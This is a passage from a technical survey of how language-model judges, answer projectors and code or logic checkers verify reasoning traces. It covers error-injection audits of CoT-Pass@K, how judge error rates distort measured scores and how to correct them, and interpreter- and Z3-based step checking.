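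- **Wrong intermediate number:** one number near the middle changes slightly, and the answer stays right.
- **Truncation:** the last quarter of the reasoning disappears, and the right answer follows the gap.
- **Wrong final answer:** only the number on the answer line changes.
- **Consistent wrong answer:** the same wrong number replaces the right answer everywhere in the trace.

In Beth's problem, a solution with a wrong final answer would contain the correct step "96 ÷ 16 = 6" but give 7 as the answer. The consistent version would contain "96 ÷ 16 = 7" and also give 7. A judge can catch the first error by comparing two lines, but to catch the second it has to do the division or solve the problem.

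Each judge followed the metric's original instructions and gave three verdicts per solution, and the majority verdict counted. Wen and colleagues used R1-distill as their judge. The table shows how often each judge accepted each version.

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.6 (%) | R1-distill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| Wrong intermediate number | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
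| Truncation | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Wrong final answer | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning led to a drop of 3 to 8 points. A wrong final answer had a far larger effect on V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, but both were more lenient when the wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though that version contains more false statements. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers either way.

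Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the reasoning and the answer dominates the verdicts of the two larger judges. This seems too strong for V4-Flash, whose acceptance rate fell by 75 points when the final answer was wrong and recovered only 6.5 points when the reasoning was made to agree with it. Qwen3.6's rate fell by 64 points and recovered 20. Both judges must also have had some way of telling that the answer was wrong. Qwen3.6 accepted a consistent wrong answer 71 percent of the time when it was within 1 percent of the right one, but only 26 percent of the time when it was more than double the right one. Qwen3.6 therefore seems to have been checking whether the answer was plausible more than checking each calculation.

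The judges may have taken the wrong intermediate number for a typing slip, because the program changed it in only one place and the following lines still used the original value. The traces were also long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, and the number might have belonged to a side calculation or an abandoned attempt. The researchers did not check by hand whether later steps depended on it. They point out that a slip can't explain why two judges preferred the consistent wrong answer to the plain one. That is a fair reply about wrong answers, but it doesn't show how the judges would treat a serious error in the middle of a trace with a right answer.

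### What the metric still adds

If a judge approves nearly every right answer, CoT-Pass@K will be almost equal to Pass@K. With 64 attempts per problem, the difference is the share of problems with at least one right answer but no approved reasoning. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, this difference averaged 19.7 points for older solvers from the Qwen2.5 family and 4.1 points for newer ones from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

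This narrowing alone does not show that the judge fails to check the steps. A perfect judge would also find a small difference if newer solvers rarely reached right answers through bad reasoning. Qwen3.6 approved only 61.6 percent of the older solvers' right answers, compared with 94.8 percent of the newer solvers' right answers. Since all these answers were right, it must have objected to something else in the traces, except where it got the problem wrong itself. Nobody checked whether its objections were sound.

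Part of the narrowing comes from how solved problems are counted. A single approval is enough to count a problem as solved, and newer solvers have more chances at one because they often get a problem right dozens of times in 64 attempts. But when Taşaltı and colleagues looked only at problems with one or two correct attempts, the judge still approved 66 percent of the newer solvers' solutions and 23 percent of the older solvers'.

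Limits on output length also affect the metric. A judge that runs out of tokens gives no verdict, so a good solution can go unapproved. A second judge, Gemma 4, ran out on 33 to 54 percent of its judgments of Qwen3.5's solutions to competition problems. For the newer solvers in reasoning mode, the difference between the two metrics was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6 on the same solutions. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished judgments as approvals would remove 93 percent of the 5.7 points. The solver's token limit had a much larger effect on the scores themselves. On the English AIME problems, raising it from about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens increased Pass@64 from 40.0 to 96.7 percent, while the difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at exactly zero.

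The audit also raises a problem with the strictest of Wen and colleagues' three versions, in which the judge must say yes every time. Under that rule, R1-distill accepted only 36.4 percent of the unaltered solutions but 67.4 percent of the truncated ones. It often ended without a clear verdict, which the rule counts as a rejection. These traces were much longer than those a Qwen2.5 model writes, so the rates may not carry over to their experiment. But they show that a stricter voting rule can penalise solutions for something other than bad reasoning.

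Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judged metric publish the judge's response to injected errors and report the metric next to its judge-free version at more than one token limit. The error-injection test takes fairly little compute; theirs used about a sixth of the tokens that the main judge used to evaluate the solvers.

### Noticing an error and finding it

Judges do much better when the injected error breaks a whole step and the trace is short. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions from PRM800K, with a median length of 13 steps, in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. They had a language model rewrite one step from the middle so that it sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it, and left the later steps, including the conclusion, unchanged.

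Three judges did two tasks. In the first, they received only the altered step and the steps before it, and judged whether the altered step followed. In the second, they received the whole trace and had to identify the first step that didn't follow, or report that there was none. A false alarm is an objection to an unaltered solution.

| Judge | One step: errors caught (%) | One step: false alarms (%) | Whole trace: errors caught (%) | Whole trace: right step named (%) | Whole trace: false alarms (%) |
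|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

o4-mini judged well when it had to check only one specified step, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91. It caught 93 percent of the errors that consisted of changed numbers, such as "4! = 24" in place of "5! = 120". The judges in the CoT-Pass@K audit missed almost all changes of a similar kind. Those judges were different models, and they also had to find one changed number in thousands of words.

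The judges' high detection rates on whole traces are misleading. All three judges caught about nine in ten errors, but they also flagged 40 to 55 percent of the flawless solutions, so their balanced accuracy was only 0.67 to 0.77. A judge can also get credit for catching an error when it flagged a different step. The judges identified the right step in 56 to 68 percent of the altered traces, and on average they placed the error too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

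The judges were more lenient about missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 percent of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4. With 70 percent deleted, the average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3, where 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. The reference scores averaged 2.2 and came from GPT-4.1, which had the original solution and a list of what was missing. The judges were therefore more generous than a better-informed model, though human graders might have set a different standard.

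### Flaws that solvers make themselves

When researchers inject errors into solutions, they know the correct verdict in advance, but the errors may not resemble the mistakes that solvers make. Yeadon and colleagues used only errors that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had made on their own, and asked eight judges to name the first false step in each trace, if there was one. They did not count an omitted derivation as an error unless it led to a false statement, so many of the flawed solutions in Sun and colleagues' study would have passed.

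Among the traces with right answers, the judges did little better than chance at telling flawed traces from clean ones. Without the reference answer, they flagged on average about half of the 24 flawed traces and about a third of the 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.586.

Only two of the 24 traces had a failure in the main argument. The judges flagged those two 88 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for side remarks and for mistakes in exploratory or repaired work, and 57 percent for harmless numerical slips. Two traces are far too few to establish a pattern, but these judges may have been better at noticing the errors that mattered.

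*ReasoningFlow* (2026) also found that solvers mostly don't use their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. A judge that ignores an abandoned false start can still correctly decide whether an argument supports its conclusion, but it would score poorly on a test that counts every false statement.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of right answers from three weaker solvers with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper identifies flawed reasoning using a cut-off on its own reasoning score, so part of the contrast with the physics traces may be due to how it was measured.

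The best evidence in favour of judges comes from Ai, He and Guo (2026). *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* studied methods that reduce hardware demands by discarding parts of what a model has stored about the text so far. Under these methods, the model often still gave the right answer but could no longer justify it. A Claude model judged whether the reasoning was fully correct, and a human auditor independently labelled 400 of the outputs. The judge and auditor agreed on 94.6 percent of these, and scored 0.89 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement. Judges can evidently recognise some unsupported right answers even when no one has planted the errors. However, the flaws may have been easy to see, since some outputs gave an answer with no justification at all. The 400 outputs also included other kinds of cases, so the overall agreement rate doesn't show how well the judge did on right answers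 with flawed reasoning.

### Whether it helps to give the judge the answer

A judge given the right answer could, in principle, focus on checking the steps instead of solving the problem. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by giving judges different amounts of information.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy | Share of flawed traces where it named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Question and trace | 0.637 | 0.261 |
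| The same, plus the reference answer labelled as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The same, plus the reference answer labelled as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Its own first verdict, then the correct answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 0.418 |
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden and no reference answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |

Knowing the correct answer seems to help the judges a great deal, but nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers. The share of these traces that the judges flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed traces with right answers, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. The instructions had warned the judges that a right answer can follow a false step. Across all traces with right answers, flawed or not, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.586 to 0.597.

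*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on PRMBench. Four models looked for redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions, with and without the correct answer. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and error type, and its effect in the twelfth was negligible.

In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept the traces the same and changed only the answer they gave the judge as correct. For 82 traces with wrong answers, they told seven of the judges that the trace's own answer was correct. The judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these traces than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact false step without being given an answer. The objection disappeared in 98 of these cases when the judge was given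 the trace's wrong answer as correct, but in only 2 when it was given the true answer.

The researchers also tested the reverse by presenting another model's wrong answer as the correct one for 50 clean traces. The share of traces that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the new objections, the judge located the error in a reasoning step, although the reference labels marked every step as correct. Judges can therefore report a nonexistent error in the steps because the trace's answer differs from the one they were given as correct.

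A judge can reasonably trust an answer it has been told is correct, but its score then combines the ability to compare answers with the ability to check arguments, and skill at comparing answers can hide weakness at checking arguments. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing judges without the answer and reporting results separately for traces with right and wrong answers. False reference answers also occur outside experiments, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Better judges were no less vulnerable to them. Fable 5, the most accurate judge when given no answer, flagged 83 percent of the flawed traces in that condition and 19 percent when told that their wrong answers were correct.

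## How verifier strength changes the measured score

Verifiers accept some flawed solutions and reject some sound ones, but evaluators often report the share of solutions a verifier accepts as the solver's true score. The gap between that share and the true score depends on how often the verifier makes each kind of error and how often the solver's solutions are sound.

### The measured score of a judge

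Let *p* be the true share of correct solutions. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct solutions and, by mistake, a share 1 − TNR of the incorrect ones. The measured score *m* is the sum of the two:

m = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Suppose one solver has a true score of 40 and another has a true score of 70. Two judges of different quality would report:

| Judge | True score of 40 | True score of 70 | Gap |
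|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.95, TNR 0.90 | 44 | 69.5 | 25.5 |
| TPR 0.90, TNR 0.50 | 66 | 78 | 12 |

The first judge's score for the better solver is almost exactly right, but only because the judge's errors nearly cancel out. In every 100 solutions, it rejects 3.5 of the 70 correct ones and accepts 3 of the 30 incorrect ones. The second judge accepts half of all incorrect solutions, which raises the weaker solver's score more because that solver produces twice as many of them.

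Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the gap:

m = (1 − TNR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)

The first term is the same for both solvers, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often. It also equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. The two judges in the table have J values of 0.85 and 0.40. Fable 5, the best judge in Yeadon and colleagues' physics tests, had a J of about 0.69 without the reference answer, so it would shrink a true 30-point gap to about 21 points.

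A judge with any positive J ranks the solvers correctly on average, as long as its error rates are the same for both. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 12-point gap takes about six times as many questions as detecting a 30-point gap.

### Recovering the true score

If the judge's rates are known, the formula can be solved for *p*:

p = (m + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

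For the second judge and the weaker solver, this gives (0.66 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.40, the true score. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. Comparing the judge's grades with human labels of correct or incorrect on the same sample of solutions gives estimates of TPR and TNR. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formulas.

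The correction removes bias but magnifies random error, because it divides by J. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where *n* is the number of solutions the judge grades for the score, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge grades an unlimited number of solutions and people label 100 of each kind. For the solver with a true score of 40, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points with the better judge and 16 points with the worse one. If people simply graded 200 of the solver's solutions and nobody used a judge, the margin would be about 7 points. The worse judge therefore makes the estimate less precise than having no judge at all.

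Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the judge's two rates are equal and the labelled sample is large, the judge is worth using only if both rates are above about 0.85. The threshold is higher for solvers with very high or very low true scores. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot responses. The same arithmetic applies to judging reasoning, though neither benchmark tests that.

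The correction can also give an impossible, negative score, which happens when *m* is lower than the estimate of 1 − TNR. This happens easily when the labelled sample contains few incorrect solutions. With only three, the estimate of TNR can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels of the relevant kind for one dataset, and three of its four corrected scores were below zero. Nor can any correction recover defects from a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged none of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed in a batch of automated customer transactions.

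### When the rates differ between solvers

Lee and colleagues show that evaluators can measure a judge's TPR and TNR once and reuse them for every solver, provided that both rates stay the same. The share of correct solutions can differ between the labelled sample and the new test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) explicitly assumes that the rates stay the same. It measures GPT-5.4's rates on 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific peer reviews and applies them to 65,704 pairs.

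If the judge's rates differ between solvers, correcting every score with the same rates can make a comparison worse. Suppose two solvers are each right half the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 for both. Its TNR is 0.80 for the first solver but only 0.40 for the second, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The measured scores are 57.5% and 77.5%, a 20-point gap between equally good solvers. Correcting both with the first solver's rates gives 50% and 76.7%, which widens the false gap to nearly 27 points.

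Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
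| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate rates for each solver | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared rates, the 95 percent intervals were entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently picked the wrong solver. Separate rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide because J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

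PPI++ starts from the solver's accuracy on the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's scores on the test set and on the labelled sample. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm. In biology, PPI++ put the right solver ahead but overestimated its lead. It also needs human labels for every solver. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased when the labelled sample is easier or harder than the test set. Fiedler's labelled samples came from the same benchmark as the test set, which favours PPI++.

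Fiedler recommends reporting J for each solver and checking whether the values differ, but the shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the two solvers were almost tied and the differences in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

### What makes the rates change

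The most systematic evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both solvers and judges. The test set contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. Each solver attempted every problem 64 times, and the average success rate across all 15 models determined the problem's difficulty. The judges then graded up to eight of each solver's attempts per problem without seeing the reference answer. Where possible, half of the graded attempts were correct.

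The share of correct solutions that the judges accepted (TPR) rose steadily as the problems got easier, while the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (TNR) had no consistent relationship with difficulty. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct solution because their own answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1 percent of the cases where a judge rejected a correct solution to a hard problem.

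The true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong solutions a verifier rejects, depended mainly on the solver. To make the comparison fair, it included only problems on which every solver had made at least one error. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of wrong solutions by Llama 3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. Even with a perfect true positive rate (TPR), its J (TPR + TNR − 1) for Qwen3-32B's solutions would be just 0.17. Weaker solvers often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors, while stronger solvers carried an early mistake consistently through a well-organised solution.

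A change like this can hide the narrowing of score gaps that the formula predicts. Suppose two solvers have true scores of 40 and 70, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 for both but a TNR of 0.68 for the weaker solver and 0.17 for the stronger. The measured scores are 57.2 and 91.4. The gap of 34 points is close to the true 30, even though the judge accepts 83 percent of the stronger solver's wrong solutions. A realistic gap therefore doesn't show that the judge can find errors.

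Judges that solved more problems themselves were also better at judging overall, and the relationship was close to a straight line. But it took three different forms when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty:

| Problems | Average success rate of solvers | Effect of a more capable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | little; balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 0.65, and in the other subjects it stayed flat |
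| Medium | 40–50% | steady improvement |
| Easy | 80–90% | steady improvement until the judge solved about 90% of the problems itself, then much faster improvement |

A stronger judge helps most on medium problems and on easy ones that it can almost always solve. On hard questions about reasoning in ordinary language, judges did worse than chance, whatever their ability. The models tested are much weaker than today's best, so problems that were hard for them may now be medium or easy. But on a benchmark that is hard for current judges, accuracy could again stop improving with ability.

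Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference, which could exaggerate both trends. The expert labels in ProcessBench showed that right answers rest on flawed steps more often when problems are hard. A judge that correctly rejected such solutions for their reasoning would have a lower TPR. Wrong reference answers could similarly lower TNR for strong solvers. These solvers make fewer real errors, so a larger share of their answers marked wrong may be right, and a judge that accepted those answers would appear to miss errors. The researchers' examples of consistent but mistaken solutions suggest that the fall in TNR is at least partly real.

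The researchers also used judges to filter solutions, which can narrow the gap between solvers for a different reason. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma 2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2-9B. When GPT-4o discarded the solutions it thought were wrong, the gap among the rest fell to 2.5 points. The researchers checked the remaining solutions against the reference answers, so the improvement was real. The smaller solver gained more because its errors were easier to catch.

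### Small judges that have the answer

A judge's own problem-solving ability matters much less when it receives the reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge saw the question, the solver's reasoning and the reference answer, along with a reference solution if the dataset had one. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting, and a program determined the correct verdict by comparing the solver's final answer with the reference answer.

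The best judge, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the program 89.55 percent of the time. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, agreed 88.22 percent of the time. Both had a limit of ten tokens and an instruction to look only at the final answer. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, agreed 43.15 percent of the time under the same limit and 65.53 percent when it could reason first, so a judge still needs some basic competence.

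Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automatic evaluation doesn't require large proprietary models. That may be true for matching answers, but their test gives little information about finding errors in reasoning. They tested 13 judges both with a ten-token limit and with room to reason. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 did better with the limit, which makes sense if the task is to compare two numbers. On general reasoning questions, 8 of the 13 did better with more room.

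A judge's overall agreement with the program also depends on how often the solvers are right. On GSM8K, the two solvers were right 95.45 and 82.49 percent of the time, so a judge that accepted every solution would agree with the program on about 89 percent of them but have a J of 0. Correcting a measured score therefore requires separate figures for the judge's TPR and TNR, even when its accuracy is near 90 percent.

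### Changing the projector

Projectors have no TPR or TNR, because they choose an answer instead of giving a verdict, but their strength can also affect the gap between solvers. Yan and colleagues ran their two-stage scheme with several projectors and measured the gap in points between the best and worst of six solvers:

| Benchmark | Standard scoring | Self-projector | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
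| ARC-Challenge | 13.2 | 10.7 | 5.2 | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 29.2 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 66 | 55 | 53 | – |

An early version of the paper concludes that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models. The published version adds that standard tests underestimate smaller models, because the scheme draws out better reasoning and removes formatting errors. Both versions state that the gap between models shrinks as the projector gets more powerful. The GPQA-Diamond figures fit that claim, but on GPQA-Main the gap is larger with GPT-4o than with either of the other projectors.

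Better reasoning could explain part of the drop from standard scoring to projection, but not any difference between projectors, because they all receive the same traces.

Formatting explains much of the first drop in the gap. If each solver's unreadable outputs in the standard test were correct as often as its readable ones, the standard gap on GPQA-Diamond would be about 29 points instead of 37.4. On GPQA-Main, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 29.2 to about 22. Most of the remaining drop comes from the best solver, Phi-4, which loses 6.6 points on Diamond and 7.6 on Main when the options are hidden, so it isn't evidence of hidden ability in the weaker solvers.

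### How a projector can shrink the gap

The score from a projector follows a formula much like the one for a judge. Let *a* be the share of traces that reach the right conclusion. Let *h* be the projector's hit rate on those traces, meaning how often it picks the right option, and let *g* be its hit rate on the rest. Then

score = a × h + (1 − a) × g

If *h* and *g* are the same for two solvers, the gap between their measured scores is the gap in *a* multiplied by *h* − *g*. Yan and colleagues' test with expert explanations gave an estimated *h* of about 0.98 for Phi-4 on GPQA. Random guessing among four options gives a *g* of 0.25. The table shows the effect on two solvers whose traces reach the right conclusion 20 and 50 percent of the time.

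| Hit rate on the other traces (*g*) | Weaker solver | Stronger solver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 49.0 | 29.4 |
| 0.25, random guessing | 39.6 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| 0.45, better than guessing | 55.6 | 71.5 | 15.9 |

A projector can do better than guessing if the options contain clues or the trace reveals enough of the question to solve it. *Artifacts or Abduction?* (2024), by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, is about how models answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues' small model beat chance that way. A strong projector could therefore narrow the gap by answering more questions itself. GSM8K has no options to guess from, which may be why its gap barely changes between the self-projector and Phi-4.

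The experiment with "None of the other choices" is the clearest case of the projection stage changing the gap. With Phi-4 as the projector, the gap on GPQA-Diamond fell from 19.7 to 8.6 points. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions, but the solvers never saw the options, so this option should not have affected their traces.

The formula describes the result well. With *h* at 0.98 and *g* at 0.25 in the original test, the scores of the best and worst solvers imply that 36 and 9 percent of their traces, respectively, reached the right conclusion. To match their scores with the new option, *h* must fall to about 0.66 and *g* must rise to about 0.34. Any two scores can be fitted by adjusting *h* and *g*, but these values also predict the other four solvers' scores to within three points. The projector apparently often failed to pick "None" when the trace was right and often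 picked it when the trace was wrong.

On ARC-Challenge, switching from self-projector to Phi-4 raised the scores of the three smallest solvers by 5.5 to 7.3 points and those of the two larger Qwen models by about 2. Phi-4 might have answered some of these easy questions itself, which would raise *g*. Another plausible explanation is that small models are worse at matching a trace to an option. Given expert explanations for GPQA-Diamond, Llama picked the right option 92.9 percent of the time and Phi-4 98.5 percent. Replacing Llama with Phi-4 would therefore raise *h* for Llama's traces. A no-trace baseline for each projector would help separate the two effects.

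When GPT-4o replaced Phi-4 as the verifier on GPQA-Diamond, the gap between the best and worst solvers shrank further. The best solver, Phi-4, lost 4 points (eight of the 198 questions), while the worst, Gemma, gained 3.5 (seven questions). Neither guessing nor solving explains this change. A higher *g* would raise every solver's score, and the weakest solvers' scores most, but the average over the six solvers hardly moved, from 39.6 to 40.0.

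### How much could be chance

With 198 questions, a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so its 95 percent margin of error is nearly 7 points either way. The gap between best and worst is especially noisy because it uses only the two most extreme of six scores. If six solvers had the same ability and independent errors, the expected gap would still be about 9 points. The expected gap is smaller here because the solvers all answer the same questions, so their errors are not independent. Even so, some of the 12.1 points that remain with GPT-4o could be due to chance.

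Comparing two projectors on the same traces is more precise, because only questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. Yan and colleagues don't report how many such questions there were. If there were 30 for the best solver, a net loss of eight would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real change.

When GPT-4o replaced Phi-4 as the projector, the best solver's total fell from 102 to 94 on GPQA-Diamond but rose from 203 to 211 on GPQA-Main, which includes all the Diamond questions. If both results used the same traces, its score on the other 250 Main questions rose from 101 to 117. Because the effect reverses between two parts of the same benchmark, it is more likely to be noise, or something specific to the questions, than a general result of using a stronger projector.

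### Disagreement between projectors and between judges

Yan and colleagues' better evidence for projectors is that the choice of model affects the score less than it does for judges. For each solver, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest scores that different models gave the same traces. The table shows the range of these differences across solvers, in points.

| Benchmark and models | Between projectors | Between judges |
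|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, open-weight | 6.6–7.6 | 8.2–31.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, open-weight | 2.0–10.1 | 11.6–23.7 |
| GPQA-Main, open-weight | 2.2–5.8 | 9.6–27.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, frontier | 1.0–3.5 | 5.6–10.6 |

(The appendix gives about 4 points, not 2.0, for the lowest projector figure on GPQA-Diamond.)

Much of this difference follows from the two formulas. A projector has to choose an option, so on traces with wrong conclusions its hit rate should stay fairly close to chance unless it finds clues or solves the problem. On traces with right conclusions, nearly all projectors do well. If 40 percent of traces are right, projectors with *h* of 0.93 and 0.99 and the same *g* of 0.25 give scores only 2.4 points apart. Nothing similar limits how many solutions a judge accepts, and the two judges at the start of this section gave the same solver scores of 44 and 66.

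The ranking of the frontier solvers also varied less between projectors than between judges. With all three projectors, DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning ranked first, the same model without reasoning second, and GPT-4.1 third. GPT-4.1 also ranked last with every judge, but the order of the other two varied. The gap between first and last ranged from 10.6 to 13.6 points with projectors and from 7.1 to 19.2 with judges.

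The choice of projector can still affect the measured score. On GPQA-Diamond, it changed Qwen 2.5-14B's score by up to 10.1 points, while the 14B and 32B Qwen models differed by only 3 points when Phi-4 was the projector. Two evaluators who used different projectors could therefore rank these solvers differently even if they scored the same traces.

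## Checkers that compute instead of judging

A judge's own errors affect its scores. A checker computes its verdict instead, so it gives the same result for 237 + 321 every time, however confident the trace sounds. But most traces are ordinary prose, so a language model usually has to translate each step into code or a formula before a checker can test it. If the model translates a step wrongly, the checker can return a correct verdict on a statement that differs from the original step.

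### Running the arithmetic

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested how well Llama 3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, could verify sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. The model's accuracy fell as the sums got longer, but most of the drop disappeared when it could write and run code.

T1 uses an interpreter to help a small model choose among its own solutions. The model writes code for the calculations in a solution, an interpreter runs the code, and the model compares the output with the result in the solution. It discards the solution if the two differ. A reward model then scores the remaining solutions, and T1 selects the one with the highest score. In one example, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, so the total is 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. An ordinary verifier approves every step of a solution that gives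 250, but running the code reveals the error.

Llama 3.2-1B outperformed a single attempt by Llama 3.1-8B when it could choose among 64 solutions to each competition problem in this way. This comparison measures the accuracy of final answers, so it doesn't show how often the verdicts matched human labels. Kang and colleagues also prove that a model with a calculator doesn't need to memorise any sums to verify them. But the proof assumes that the model sends the right sum to the calculator and reads the result correctly, and a real model can fail at either.

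An interpreter also can't tell whether a calculation was the right one to do. In the problem about Beth's cookies, output B adds 4 batches to 2 dozen and gets 6, which is correct arithmetic. The step "A dozen is 10, so 8 × 10 = 80 cookies" also passes if the code contains only the multiplication. Code that solved the whole problem again would catch the second error, but it would still accept output B because 6 is the right answer. (The runnable formulas in Yan and colleagues' two-stage scheme use an interpreter to produce an answer, not to check steps.)

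### Polling a trace while the solver writes it

Long traces contain guesses, false starts and corrections, so a program can't easily tell which intermediate results the solver has settled on. Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, have the solver report them. In a maze problem, the procedure is:

1. At regular intervals, such as after a set number of line breaks, the system copies the unfinished trace.
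2. It adds a short instruction to the copy, asking the solver to list its moves so far in a fixed format.
3. A program checks whether the moves follow the layout of the maze. Meanwhile, the solver continues the original trace.
4. If the program finds an error, the system cuts the original trace back to that point, inserts a description of the error and lets the solver continue from there.

If there is no error, the original trace stays as it would have been without the checks. Bhat and colleagues tested the method on mazes, maps, logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and programs written with proofs. The method raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points over ordinary reasoning and used less than 1.5 times as many tokens. It helped most on mazes and maps, where the intermediate checks test something different from the final answer.

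The accuracy gain shows that the feedback helps, but not how often the checker is wrong. With feedback, the benchmark score measures the solver and checker together. To evaluate the solver alone, an evaluator could have the checker record errors without interrupting. The check would still depend on the solver listing its moves accurately, because the program can't detect an illegal move that the solver leaves out or corrects in the list.

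### Translating a step into logic

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) extends checking to subjects such as law and medicine. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a program called Z3 checks whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. If it doesn't follow, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense.

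Suppose a trace says that Charlie was born in 2005 and then that "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The second step becomes

age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

Z3 can't derive this from the birth year alone, because nothing yet connects birth years with ages. The model therefore adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year:

for all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

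Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

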